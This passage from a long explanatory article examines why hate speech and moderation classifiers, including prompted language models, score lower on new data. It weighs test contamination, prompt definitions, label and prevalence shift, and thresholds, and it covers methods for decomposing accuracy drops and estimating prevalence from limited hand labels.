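The claim that Sol was fitted to none of the four datasets needs a qualification, because Paschalides and colleagues can't rule out that its training text included the test posts. The datasets have been public for years, and companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the web. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes this kind of overlap as a widely recognised threat, because it can inflate scores.

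*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) distinguishes between a model seeing only the texts during training and seeing them with their labels. The distinction matters because a model could learn how three annotators labelled a tweet from the labelled file, but not from the tweet alone. Outsiders can't check which kind of exposure a closed model had, and even a search of the training data for matching text could miss translated copies.

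If Sol's training data included HateCheck, that could have raised its score of 0.976 on that dataset. Exposure is a poor explanation for its 0.682 on MHS, since training on the answers should raise a score. But if the training data included one dataset with its labels and another without them, some of the spread in Sol's scores would reflect memorization rather than the difficulty of the posts.

### The same posts with and without a definition

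Comparing datasets can't isolate the effect of a definition, because the posts and annotators change too. Paschalides and colleagues therefore also ran models twice on the same posts. In one run, the prompt contained only the task and the label names. In the other, it also included the dataset's definition and a description of each label. They made 28 comparisons, covering the six decision-model setups and CoPE on all four datasets. The experiment didn't include GPT-6 Sol, so the results don't show how much the definition helped the strongest model.

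Adding the definition to the prompt changed between 3% and 28% of a decision model's answers. Agreement with the dataset's labels improved significantly in 8 of the 28 comparisons, worsened significantly in 8, and showed no clear change in 12.

Adding the definition to the prompt had inconsistent effects. With SemIf using Qwen3.5-4B, a small free model, it raised macro-F1 by 10.3 points on HateXplain but lowered it by 7.2 points on Dynamic. On Dynamic, it changed 21% of the model's answers, 7% from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong. CoPE, which was trained to use definitions given in a prompt, lost about two points on each dataset.

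Even the gains may not come from the particular definition's content. In early experiments, the researchers used a generic definition of their own that matched none of the datasets. On HateXplain, it raised the same SemIf model's score by 11.0 points, slightly more than the definition chosen for that dataset did. Any text explaining that insults and profanity aren't automatically hateful might have had a similar effect.

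*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) also varied the definition in the prompt on three datasets and found that the effects differed between models in a complicated way.

When adding a definition to the prompt doesn't improve a model's score, the model may be ignoring the definition, or it may be following the definition when the dataset's annotators did not. You can't tell which from a score measured against the annotators' labels.

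Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested the first explanation by swapping the definitions between labels, so that the label "rally" might come with the definition of another kind of protest. A model that follows the definitions should swap its answers too. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B, a small free model, gave the answer that fitted the new definition 10.8% of the time and the answer that fitted the label's original meaning 55.8% of the time. Training the model on labelled examples made it more accurate in the ordinary test, but also made it rely more on the original meanings.

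The swap is a strange instruction, and a careful human might also suspect a mistake. The texts weren't social media posts, and larger models may follow instructions better. Still, the experiment shows a model can score well with a definition in its prompt while relying mostly on what it already associates with the label's name. The risk is greatest for a user whose definition of "hate" is unusual.

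The second explanation also has support. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) relabelled 1,600 tweets by hand to test a system under the United Nations' definition of hate speech, because the labels in existing tweet datasets didn't always fit that definition. Anyone who writes a new definition faces the same problem, because the old labels can't show whether a model applies it correctly.

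### Splitting the definition into questions

If a model handles a long definition badly, it might do better with several short questions. For the MHS dataset, Paschalides and colleagues asked the model whether a comment targeted someone for an innate characteristic, and whether it was hostile or malicious. A fixed rule counted the comment as hateful only if both answers were yes. The Dynamic dataset needed three questions, about the target, the writer's intent and the type of abuse.

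Across ten models on Dynamic, MHS and HateXplain, splitting the definition significantly improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. On HateCheck it helped no model and hurt three. Neither OpenAI model gained significantly on any dataset.

The largest gain and the largest loss both came from requiring every answer to be yes, which makes a model flag less text. SemIf with a smaller Qwen model had flagged almost every MHS comment, so the extra question about the target removed 1,255 false alarms and raised its score from 0.220 to 0.578. Decider had not been flagging too much on HateCheck, and the rule cut its recall from 76% to 17% and its score from 0.730 to 0.390.

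Asking a single question with a better threshold can often work as well as splitting the definition into several questions. The researchers compared the two methods for three models on three datasets. Splitting was significantly better in one of the nine cases, and the new threshold was significantly better in three. However, choosing the threshold took 200 labelled posts, which someone using an off-the-shelf model wouldn't have.

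In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) had eight language models answer ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it contained a slur, dehumanised anyone or quoted hateful words without endorsing them. They then trained a decision tree on one labelled dataset to learn which combinations of answers its annotators had counted as hateful. For comparison, they also trained the same eight models directly on the dataset's posts and labels.

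Eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters were trained on MHS, HateXplain or Stormfront (posts from a white supremacist forum) and tested on all three, as well as on HateCheck and ETHOS, a small set of social media texts. The table averages the results over the eight models.

| Training data (AUC) | Same dataset: checklist | Same dataset: trained model | Other datasets: checklist | Other datasets: trained model | Models for which the checklist did better elsewhere |
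|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHS | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0 of 8 |
| HateXplain | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 5 of 8 |
| Stormfront | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 3 of 8 |

The checklist did worse on familiar data, but its score fell less on other datasets and sometimes rose. It rose after training on MHS or HateXplain because some of the other datasets, such as HateCheck, are easier. Girón and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the AUC on a new dataset by the AUC on the familiar one. This ratio can be high even when both AUCs are low, and random guessing would score 100%. The checklist had the higher AUC on new data in only 8 of 24 comparisons, and in none after training on MHS.

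Two weak language models lower the checklist's averages. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the checklist trained on HateXplain had an AUC of only 0.57 on other datasets, compared with 0.79 for the directly trained model. The checklist also did poorly with the compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama. One large Mistral model skews the comparison in the checklist's favor, because its directly trained version had an AUC of only 0.66 on other datasets after training on HateXplain, compared with 0.90 for its checklist version.

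Model size seems to matter more than the checklist. BERT, an older and much smaller model, fell from 0.87 on HateXplain to 0.69 on the other datasets. Most of the larger models stayed above 0.82 even when the researchers trained them directly. Some of the large drops in earlier studies may therefore be due to the small models available at the time.

After training on MHS, BERT had an AUC of 0.66 on HateCheck, which is poor but better than guessing. DistilBERT is closely related to BERT, so its 54-point loss in HateDecide, to a macro-F1 of 0.273 on the same kind of transfer, probably came partly from a threshold that suited MHS but not HateCheck.

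### Emotion, stance and other labels

Hate speech is an unusually disputed category, so language models might do better on other categories. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) gave 19 language models the instructions for 18 labelling tasks, without training the models on any of the tasks. They compared the models' results with those of RoBERTa, an older model that another team had trained on each task's labels in 2023. The table shows results for five tasks that use social media or support messages.

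| Task (macro-F1) | Random guessing | RoBERTa trained on the task | Best of the 19 language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance of a tweet | 0.333 | 0.361 | 0.758 |
| Emotion in a tweet | 0.167 | 0.716 | 0.619 |
| Whether a word's meaning differs between posts | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.849 |
| Role of a comment in a Reddit discussion | 0.143 | 0.496 | 0.711 |
| Empathy in peer-support messages | 0.333 | 0.716 | 0.314 |

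The best language model still scored below RoBERTa on 9 of the 17 tasks with a published RoBERTa score. That comparison favours the language models, because the best one for each task is known only after testing them all. The datasets are also old and public, so Ibrahim and Zaki can't rule out that the models were trained on them.

The language models lead by a wide margin on stance partly because the trained RoBERTa hardly beat guessing. GPT-4 scored 0.760 on the same tweets in 2023, and three years of better models have not improved on that, possibly because the labels, or the way the instructions describe them, limit the score.

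The clearest failure is on empathy, where none of the 19 models did better than guessing. RoBERTa's score shows that the labels follow a pattern, but the instructions evidently didn't convey it. A user also couldn't have relied on the model's confidence to spot errors. Jev, which was given the same test, was at least 90% confident in its answers for 78% of the messages, but only 38% of those answers were right.

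Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, reduced the risk of exposure by collecting 4,000 new posts from the social network Bluesky, dated March to December 2025. They labelled the posts by hand for several harms, including threats, self-harm and sexual content. The models received the images as well as the text, with Bluesky's policy in the prompt.

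On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated, the four main models all reached an F1 of 0.92. On 1,000 random posts, the same models scored between 0.41 and 0.60. The 0.92 is only slightly better than the 0.91 that flagging every moderated post would have given, because 84% of those posts were unsafe. Google's Gemini 3.5, the best model on the random posts, wrongly flagged about two thirds of the safe posts in the moderated set but only about 1.5% of those in the random set. The safe posts in the moderated set were presumably borderline, since Bluesky had flagged them too.

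Gemini caught 18 of the 27 unsafe posts in the random set, a recall of 67%. Because there were so few unsafe posts, the margin of error is about 18 points either way. Bluesky's own system had a recall of 12%.

Unlike in HateDecide, more detailed rules helped here. They roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. One likely reason is that the researchers labelled the posts using the same Bluesky categories that they put in the prompt. Another is that the models had been flagging too many posts. When only 2.7% of posts are unsafe, almost any change that makes a model flag fewer posts will raise its precision.

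## How much of a drop comes from the posts, the labels, the prevalence and the threshold

In most of the seven cases, the posts, the labelling guidelines and the share of positives all changed at once, so those drops probably have several causes. The table gives the most likely main cause of each drop.

| Case | Earlier score | Score on new data | Metric | What changed | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
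| VADER | 0.96 | 52–76% for SentiStrength, a similar word list | F1, then accuracy | Raters, guidelines, platform | Unclear; the original test was probably easy |
| Two hate speech detectors from 2017 and 2018 | 0.931 and 0.945 | 0.475 and 0.472 | Macro-F1 | Authors, topics, guidelines | Leaked test tweets for 15 to 20 points; posts and labels for the rest |
| Schizophrenia model trained on followers of a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | AUC | Meaning of the label, platform | Labels that stood in for a diagnosis |
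| Hate speech models on a random day of Twitter | 40% | 9.4% | Average precision | Prevalence, targets of hate | Prevalence |
| Perspective API | 0.97–0.99 | 0.70–0.83 | AUC | Posts, labelling rule | Harder posts or a different rule |
| Workado's detector | 98.2% | 74.5% | Accuracy | Kind of text, probably the language model | Text shift |
| GPT-6 Sol with a definition in its prompt | 0.976 | 0.682 | Macro-F1 | Posts, definition, annotators | Harder posts, and labels that the definition doesn't fully explain |

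Only the two AUC results can be compared fairly directly, because AUC doesn't depend on prevalence or on a threshold. The schizophrenia model lost all its ability to rank people correctly, while Perspective kept roughly 40% to 70% of its advantage over random guessing. The two macro-F1 results are harder to compare, because the older detectors first sorted tweets into three classes and then into two, and the share of hateful posts also differed. A fall in average precision from 40% to 9.4% can't be compared with Workado's 24-point drop in accuracy. Even the two scores in the VADER row use different metrics and tools.

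The earlier scores also come from different sources. The makers of VADER, the two hate speech detectors, Perspective and the model that Workado sold published the earlier scores for those tools. In the other three cases, the same researchers ran both tests. For *HateDay*, the table takes the earlier score from the academic datasets rather than the constructed sentences, none of which were in Indonesian or Turkish.

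### Dividing a drop in four steps

A tester who has the maker's guidelines can divide a drop by undoing one change at a time:

1. Relabel the new posts under the maker's guidelines and score the classifier again. The gain is the share due to labelling shift.
2. Reweight the posts so that hateful ones are as common as in the maker's test. The gain is the share due to prevalence.
3. Choose the best threshold for the new posts. The gain is the share due to the threshold.
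4. Treat whatever still separates the result from the reported score as text shift.

In an invented example, a company tests a hate speech classifier on a set of posts, half of which are hateful. The classifier catches 90% of the hateful posts and flags 5% of the others, so the company reports an F1 of 0.923. The classifier has two settings, strict and lenient, and the company used the strict one. An outside team collects 1,000 posts from another platform, labels them under its own guidelines and later relabels them under the company's.

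| Company's guidelines | Team's guidelines | Posts | Flagged on strict | Flagged on lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Hateful | 150 | 105 | 120 |
| Hateful | Not hateful | 50 | 35 | 40 |
| Not hateful | Hateful | 100 | 20 | 35 |
| Not hateful | Not hateful | 700 | 28 | 45 |

Under the team's guidelines, the strict setting catches 125 of 250 hateful posts and raises 63 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.571, a drop of 35 points.

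When the same answers are scored under the company's guidelines, the classifier catches 140 of 200 hateful posts with 48 false alarms. F1 rises to 0.722, so labelling shift accounts for 15 points of the drop. Only a fifth of the posts are hateful under these guidelines, so the team counts each hateful post 2.5 times and each other post 0.625 times to restore the company's even split. This raises F1 by 7 points, to 0.795. With the lenient setting, the classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and flags 10% of the others, which raises F1 by another 5 points, to 0.842. The remaining 8 points come from text shift.

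The sizes of these shares depend on the order of the steps:

| Order of the steps | Labels | Prevalence | Threshold | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, prevalence, threshold | 15 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Labels, threshold, prevalence | 15 | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Threshold, prevalence, labels | 13 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

After relabelling, the lenient threshold catches 20 more hateful posts but adds 32 false alarms. With a fifth of the posts hateful, these nearly cancel out, and changing the threshold gains less than a point. Once the hateful posts carry more weight, the extra catches matter more and the same change gains 5 points. Both figures are correct, because the gain depends on the order in which the changes are made. A team can state which order it used, or average over all six, which here gives 14 points for the labels, 8 for prevalence and 5 for the threshold.

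The remainder is the least certain part because it contains everything the other steps didn't remove, including chance. With 200 hateful posts, a recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, which alone would put the remainder anywhere between 5 and 12 points. The remainder also includes mistakes in the maker's own test. If someone had applied this procedure to the two older hate speech detectors, the 15 to 20 points caused by leaked tweets would have looked like text shift.

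The new posts may also be harder to classify, as the Gutenberg passages were in the *SHELF* test. Training a fresh classifier on some of the new posts and testing it on the rest would show whether they are.

Relabelling isn't possible when the instructions are unpublished, as with HateXplain, or when the labels stand in for a diagnosis. Even with the instructions, new annotators may apply them differently than the original annotators did, and the remainder would include the effect of that difference.

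### Estimating the shares without relabelling

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop without asking anyone to relabel. They need labelled examples from both the maker's data (P) and the new data (Q). They then construct a shared population (S), which gives the most weight to examples that are common in both. For a post x, R_P(x) is the classifier's expected error under the labels in P, and R_Q(x) its expected error under the labels in Q. The increase in error from P to Q is the sum of three parts:

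| Part of the increase | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Average of R_P over S, minus its average over P | Difficult posts that the maker's data already contained have become more common |
| Average of R_Q over S, minus the average of R_P over S | Similar posts now have different labels |
| Average of R_Q over Q, minus its average over S | The classifier does badly on posts that were rare or absent in the maker's data |

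To find the shared population, the method trains a second classifier to predict whether an example comes from P or Q. The method then gives the most weight to examples that this classifier can't confidently assign to either one.

In one test, a model that used census data to predict whether people had jobs was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in how people's characteristics related to their employment. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the data. When they added it and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

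The definition of "employed" was the same in both states, so labels for similar-looking examples can change because information is missing, not only because the guidelines are new. On social media, the missing information might be the conversation around a post. An ambiguous phrase could be mostly hateful in one corpus and mostly harmless in another, even if the annotators followed identical rules. The method would include this difference in the effect of new guidelines, but relabelling the posts under the old guidelines would not.

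The method is harder to apply to posts than to census records, because many people share an age and occupation but few posts have the same text. A tester therefore has to compare posts by a summary, such as a language model's internal representation. If the second classifier can tell nearly all the posts apart, little shared population is left to measure. Cai and colleagues tested their method on census data and satellite images, not on text.

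They also acknowledge that the split between the two parts that measure text shift can be somewhat arbitrary. The method can measure a change in prevalence if the tester compares examples by their labels instead of their texts. It has no separate part for the threshold, so any accuracy lost to a badly placed threshold would be counted in the other parts.

### The limit set by a changed definition

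Better training can reduce the effect of text shift, but no single set of answers can satisfy two definitions that disagree. Suppose that two sets of guidelines give different labels to 15% of the posts in a corpus, and that the only labels are "hateful" and "not hateful". Where the guidelines disagree about a post, the classifier's answer must match one and contradict the other, which makes exactly one error. Where they agree, the answer makes either no errors or two. Over all posts,

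error under A + error under B = 15% + 2 × (share of posts on which A and B agree and the classifier is wrong)

The added share can't be negative, so the two error rates add up to at least 15%, and one of them must be at least 7.5%. A classifier that is perfect under the maker's guidelines is exactly 85% accurate under the others. With more than two labels, an answer can contradict both guidelines even where the two disagree, so the sum may be higher but never lower.

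In the invented example, the company's and the team's guidelines disagree on 150 of the 1,000 posts. At the strict setting, the classifier is wrong on 10.8% of posts under the company's guidelines and 18.8% under the team's. Both figures include the 7.3% of posts on which the guidelines agree and the classifier is wrong. The remaining 3.5% and 11.5% come from the posts on which the guidelines disagree.

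The limit applies to a classifier that gives only one set of answers. A language model prompted with two different definitions can give two sets, and could in principle be right under both definitions. This is the best argument for putting definitions in prompts, though in the tests by Paschalides and colleagues, definitions helped no more often than they hurt.

When a class is rare, a small disagreement between two definitions of it can lower F1 substantially. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful under each definition, but only 50 are hateful under both. The definitions disagree on 1% of posts, but a classifier that is perfect under one has an F1 of 0.50 under the other, because half of the posts it flags are wrong and it misses half of the posts it should flag.

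Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit in the other direction, on how bad the error can get:

new error ≤ old error + d + disagreement between the two labelling rules

Here d measures the difference between the two populations of posts, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they have no posts in common. The disagreement is the share of posts that the two rules label differently, in either the old or the new posts, whichever share is smaller.

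If the posts haven't changed, d is 0. The company's classifier had an error of 7.5% in its own test, so with a disagreement of 15%, its error under the new rule would then be at most 22.5%. By the earlier argument, it would also be at least 7.5%. If the posts are very different, d can exceed 1, which puts the bound above 100%, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

Ben-David and colleagues focus on the difference between the populations because they expect the labelling rules to differ little. In one of their examples, a spam filter is moved to a new user, and they assume that people generally agree about what is spam. They allow for cases where this fails. Another of their bounds uses the combined error of the single classifier that does best on the old and new data together. If that error is large, training on the old data alone can't be expected to produce a good classifier for the new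 data.

There is good reason to doubt that the disagreement is small for abuse on social media. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the definitions and posts of six datasets and concluded that most public datasets were incompatible because they defined equivalent concepts differently. For example, Waseem and Hovy's guidelines count support for certain hashtags as hate speech, while the Davidson guidelines require an expression of hatred towards a group, or an intention to demean, humiliate or insult its members. A tweet that only adds such a hashtag to a link could be hateful under Waseem and Hovy's guidelines but not under the Davidson guidelines.

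Labels can be inconsistent even within one dataset. In a set of Wikipedia comments, "obscene" was supposed to be a kind of "toxic", but Fortuna and colleagues found 317 comments that annotators had marked obscene and not toxic.

Their two experiments are weaker evidence of incompatible definitions than the guidelines are. In one, they turned the words of each post into numbers and averaged them for each class. The average for hate speech in the Davidson tweets was close to the one for the SemEval tweets but further from the one for Waseem and Hovy's. These averages also reflect topic, so two datasets with identical guidelines could be far apart if one was about football and the other about immigration.

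The other experiment tested Perspective on all six datasets, and its F1 for the same category varied widely. For toxicity, F1 was higher on the Davidson tweets than on the Wikipedia comments, but prevalence could explain much of the difference. About 83% of the Davidson tweets were hateful or offensive, so flagging every tweet would have given an F1 of 0.91. Only about 10% of the Wikipedia comments were abusive, so flagging all of them would have given about 0.18. Measuring the disagreement between the two sets of guidelines would require annotators to label the same posts under both.

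### Tests in which only the date changes

Some researchers keep the platform and labelling method the same and change only the date. If a classifier still loses accuracy, a change in how the labels are defined is unlikely to be the reason.

Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, trained two versions of each of ten language models, one on tweets from before the test period and one on an equally large mixture that included some tweets from the test period. They tested both versions on the same tweets, so harder test tweets can't explain a difference between them. The table shows losses in points of accuracy or F1, depending on the task, averaged over the ten models.

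| Task | Earlier tweets | Test tweets | Average loss from training only on earlier tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | September 2013 to 3 March 2015 | 4 to 14 March 2015 | 4.5 |
| Finding names of people, places and other things | September 2019 to August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 2.4 |
| Deciding whether a name has a given meaning | February 2020 to August 2021 | August to November 2021 | 1.7 |
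| Topic | September 2019 to August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 0.8 |
| Sentiment | February 2014 to December 2016 | 2018 | −0.1 |

The losses don't increase with the time between the training and test data. Sentiment had the longest gap and no loss. Hate speech had the largest loss, although its test period began the day after the training period ended. Ushio and Camacho-Collados suggest that models lose accuracy on tasks that depend on names and events. Models pretrained on text covering the test period lost about as much on the two name tasks as models that were not.

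Time probably explains only part of the hate speech result. The tweets come from Waseem and Hovy's dataset, in which a few people wrote most of the hateful tweets. Adding tweets from the test period could have helped the models by showing them more tweets by the same people or about the same event. The share of hateful tweets also differed between the two training sets. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados made the shares equal, the average relative gain from newer tweets fell from 5.20% to 3.06%. Prevalence in the training data thus seems to explain about two fifths of the gain. However, they equalised the shares by discarding tweets from the newer set, and making that set smaller could also have reduced the gain.

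The sentiment experiment was a weaker test of whether newer tweets help than the hate speech experiment, because at most about a sixth of its newer mixture could have come from the test period, compared with about a third for hate speech.

Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, studied longer periods. They trained classifiers on texts from one year and tested them on texts from every other year, keeping the number of texts and the share of each label the same across years. On tweets for or against gender equality, the best model's macro-F1 fell by more than 10% when it was tested on tweets from five years later, and by more than 15% on tweets from five years earlier. Losses were modest for the sentiment of tweets in general. On Amazon book reviews, performance stayed stable in later years, and in one analysis a classifier did better on future reviews than on those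 from its own year.

Changes in vocabulary seem to explain part of the drop. The range of words in the book reviews shrank over time, while tweets kept gaining new ones. Alkhalifa and colleagues measured how many of the words in the test texts also appeared in the training texts. This overlap correlated with performance at 0.49 to 0.58, depending on the dataset, so it explains only about a quarter to a third of the variation in performance.

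The control is good but not perfect. The five-year results for gender equality come from only one pair of years, 2014 and 2019. The labels also came from hashtags and emojis rather than annotators, so their meaning could change if people began to use a hashtag or an emoji ironically, even though the labelling method stayed the same.

*The Temporal Persistence of Generative Language Models in Sentiment Analysis* (Medina-Alias and Şimşek, 2023) appears at first to contradict the finding that sentiment classifiers stay accurate over time. RoBERTa, trained on tweets from 2016, had a macro-F1 of 0.727 on test tweets from 2016, 0.670 on those from 2018 and 0.687 on those from 2021. Medina-Alias and Şimşek took part in the competition from which Ushio and Camacho-Collados got their sentiment data.

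Unlike Ushio and Camacho-Collados, they compared scores on different tweets, and some samples may have been harder than others. RoBERTa scored 0.761 on the 2018 tweets that the organisers had released for development, 9 points higher than on the 2018 test set. That gap between two samples from the same year is larger than the 6-point gap between the 2016 and 2018 test sets. The two studies are consistent if the 2018 test tweets were hard for every model, however recent its training data.

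Most of these losses are much smaller than the drops in the seven cases, so the passage of time alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 20 or 40 points. Performance can still drop a lot quickly on a fast-moving topic, as when stance detection on COVID-19 tweets lost 12 points within months.

### When a test with new labels is fair

A classifier's developer might object that testing it under different labelling guidelines is unfair, because the test counts some answers as errors even though they are correct under the guidelines the classifier learned. The limit on error rates supports this objection, since even a classifier that followed its original guidelines perfectly would appear to make mistakes under the new ones.

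Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the tester wants to know. A newspaper that bans all personal insults needs to know how well a classifier finds them, so a test under the newspaper's rules is fair even though the maker had only attacks on minorities in mind. But if the classifier fails, the newspaper has learned only that it doesn't suit the newspaper's needs. It would be unfair to report that the classifier is bad at detecting attacks on minorities.

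In the invented example, 0.571 and 0.722 are both correct scores for the same answers to the same posts. A team that needs its own definition should use 0.571, and one that wants to check the company's work should start from 0.722. Publishing both would let readers see how much of the drop came from the definition.

Whether a test is fair also depends on what the maker says the model detects. If a company trains a model on people who follow a mental health charity but says it detects schizophrenia, testing it on patients is fair, even though the labels differ from those in the training data. The same test would be irrelevant if the company said only that the model detects followers of the charity.

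The claim that a classifier generalises is therefore incomplete without a specified population of posts and labelling rule, since changing either can change the result. Neither Perspective's high score on Civil Comments nor its lower scores on other data measure its general accuracy.

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* reports that studies disagree about whether a larger share of abusive posts in the training data helps. The choice of datasets may explain some of this disagreement. In the study by Swamy and colleagues, the same kind of model lost between 2 and 30 points of macro-F1, depending on the pair of datasets. With differences that large, two teams can easily reach opposite conclusions by testing on different pairs.

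## What a published score can tell a buyer or researcher

A published score estimates how well a classifier performs on posts like those in its maker's test, labelled under the maker's rules, with the same share of posts in each category, the same threshold and the same model version. A newspaper that buys the classifier to screen readers' comments will be using it on different text, probably with different rules, and almost certainly with a different share of abusive comments.

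Makers choose their own tests, so a classifier that scores badly on its maker's data is unlikely to suit anyone else. A good score is weaker evidence that it will work on other data. So is a high ranking, since Llama Guard 3 came first among four detectors on two datasets and last on a third. Chen and colleagues advise users not to rely on makers' scores, and to budget for labelling enough of their own posts to measure accuracy themselves.

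### What a maker should disclose

| What to ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Where, when and how the maker collected the test posts | A keyword search can leave out the ordinary insults that cause most false alarms |
| The labelling guidelines, and how often annotators agreed | The maker's idea of "toxic" may not be the buyer's |
| The number of test posts in each class | This gives the prevalence and the margin of error |
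| Recall and false positive rate at the recommended threshold | A buyer can use them to estimate precision at another prevalence |
| How the maker separated training posts from test posts | Copied posts or shared authors can inflate a score |
| The model version and the date of the test | A service may change without notice, as Perspective API did |
| Results by language and by group mentioned | A good average can hide a failure on one of them |

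Workado must now keep records of several of these things.

A single summary score is a poor substitute for recall and the false positive rate. Here are three invented classifiers, each with an F1 of 0.92 on a test set with half its posts hateful:

| Recall | False positive rate | F1 at 50% hateful | Precision at 1% hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 14% | 0.92 | 7% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.92 | 15% |
| 86% | 0.3% | 0.92 | 74% |

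A buyer who sees only the F1 score can't tell these classifiers apart, even though one is about ten times as precise as another on a platform where hate speech is rare. The last column is only a forecast, even for a buyer who has the two rates, because those rates may change on new posts.

### How many posts to label

To measure precision, a tester runs the classifier on local posts, draws a random sample of those it flags, and has people label them without seeing the classifier's scores. For a share p and a margin of error m, the number of posts needed at 95% confidence is

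n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Estimating precision to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 flagged posts in the worst case, when precision is near one half, and 139 when it is 90%. One person reading 100 posts an hour, the pace *HateDay* assumes for moderators, could label 385 in about four hours. The posts should come from many accounts, since 385 posts by ten people would give a much less reliable estimate.

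The same arithmetic applies to any share. In the ISAAC corpus of Reddit posts, three sentiment tools estimated the share of negative posts at 20%, 35% and 64%. Labelling 385 random posts by hand would have been enough to show which estimate was closest to a human reader's, unless the human figure fell about halfway between two of the tools' estimates.

Recall takes more work to measure, because the tester has to find hateful posts that the classifier missed. If 1% of posts are hateful, the tester has to read about 10,000 randomly sampled posts to find 100 hateful ones, which takes 100 hours. Even then, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

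Sampling by score reduces the work. Suppose that a forum has 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them hateful, and that the classifier flags 6,000. The tester divides the posts into three bands and labels a larger share of the high-scoring ones:

| Score | Posts | Truly hateful | Labelled | Found hateful | Weight | Estimated hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 900 | 600 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
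| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 80 | 500 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Low | 84,000 | 20 | 840 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The tester labels 1,940 posts and finds 94 hateful ones, whereas a random sample of that size would contain about 19. But 94 out of 1,940 is 4.8%, nearly five times the true prevalence, because the sample contains too many high-scoring posts. To correct for this, the tester weights each labelled post by the number of posts it represents. The weighted estimate is 980 hateful posts, or 0.98%. Estimated recall is 900 out of 980, or 92%, close to the true 90%.

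The recall estimate is least certain in the lowest band. Finding no hateful posts among 840 doesn't show that the other 83,160 contain none. At 95% confidence, the band could contain up to about 300, and recall would then be only 70%. A single hateful post in that sample would have added 100 hateful posts to the estimate. Sampling by score therefore lets a tester measure precision by reading relatively few posts, but a precise estimate of recall still requires reading many low-scoring ones.

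### Correcting a measured rate

Researchers often want to know what share of posts is hateful, and don't need to identify the individual posts. Counting the flagged posts gives a biased answer:

flagged share = false positive rate + (recall − false positive rate) × true share

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this relation to check whether a language model's failure rate is below a limit when another model does the judging. Solving it for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, in which specificity is the share of harmless posts that the classifier leaves unflagged:

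true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose the published recall is 90%, the published specificity is 95%, and 1% of posts are hateful. If the published rates hold, the classifier flags 5.85% of posts, and the formula correctly estimates that 1% are hateful. The table shows the estimates when a researcher uses the published rates but the real ones are different.

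| Real recall | Real specificity | Share flagged | "Corrected" share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 5.85% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 93% | 7.83% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 97% | 3.87% | −1.3% |
| 70% | 95% | 5.65% | 0.8% |

A two-point fall in specificity more than triples the estimate, and a two-point rise makes it negative. A 20-point fall in recall has much less effect, because there are 99 harmless posts for every hateful one. Developers of hate speech classifiers seldom know their specificity on another platform to within two points, so published rates are unsafe to use in this correction when the class is rare.

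Comparisons between groups have the same problem. If 1% of posts on each of two forums are hateful, but specificity is 95% on one and 93% on the other, the second will seem to have a third more hate. Its lower specificity could simply come from more swearing, or from more users mentioning that they are gay.

### Combining a few hand labels with many automatic ones

A researcher can avoid relying on published rates by labelling a random sample of the posts under study. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use such a sample to measure how far the classifier's average is off, and subtract the difference:

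estimated share = share flagged in all posts − (share flagged in the sample − share hateful in the sample)

Suppose the classifier flags 5.85% of 100,000 posts as hateful. It flags the same share of a separate labelled sample, 117 of 2,000 posts, but annotators find only 20 hateful posts in that sample, or 1%. The classifier's figure for the sample is 4.85 percentage points too high, and subtracting that error from its figure for the 100,000 posts gives an estimate of 1%.

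The method works however bad the classifier is, as long as the labelled and unlabelled posts are random samples from the same population and the classifier was not trained on the labelled ones. Labels from last year's posts or another platform don't meet the first condition, though Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of distribution shift.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The next table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, assuming a classifier with 90% recall and 95% specificity, 2,000 labelled posts and 100,000 unlabelled posts.

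| Method | 1% hateful | 50% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 0.44 | 2.19 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with both rates measured on the sample | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.97 | 1.23 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 0.41 | 1.18 |

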